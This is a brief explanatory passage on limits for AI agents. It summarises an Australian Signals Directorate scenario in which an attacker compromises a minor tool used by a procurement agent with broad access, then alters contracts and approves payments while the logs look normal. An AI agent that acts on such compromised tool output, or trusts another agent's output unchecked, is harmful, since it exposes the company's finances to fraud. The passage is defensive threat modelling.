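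Limits also make agents less useful, and people tend to loosen them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company checks the agent's permissions only when installing it, and other agents gradually come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments while the logs look normal.

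The approval would therefore have to cover the purchasing agent and everything that acts on its output. If the company later connected a second agent that paid for urgent delivery whenever an order looked late, the $5,000 limit would no longer cover the worst case, and the system would need a new assessment.
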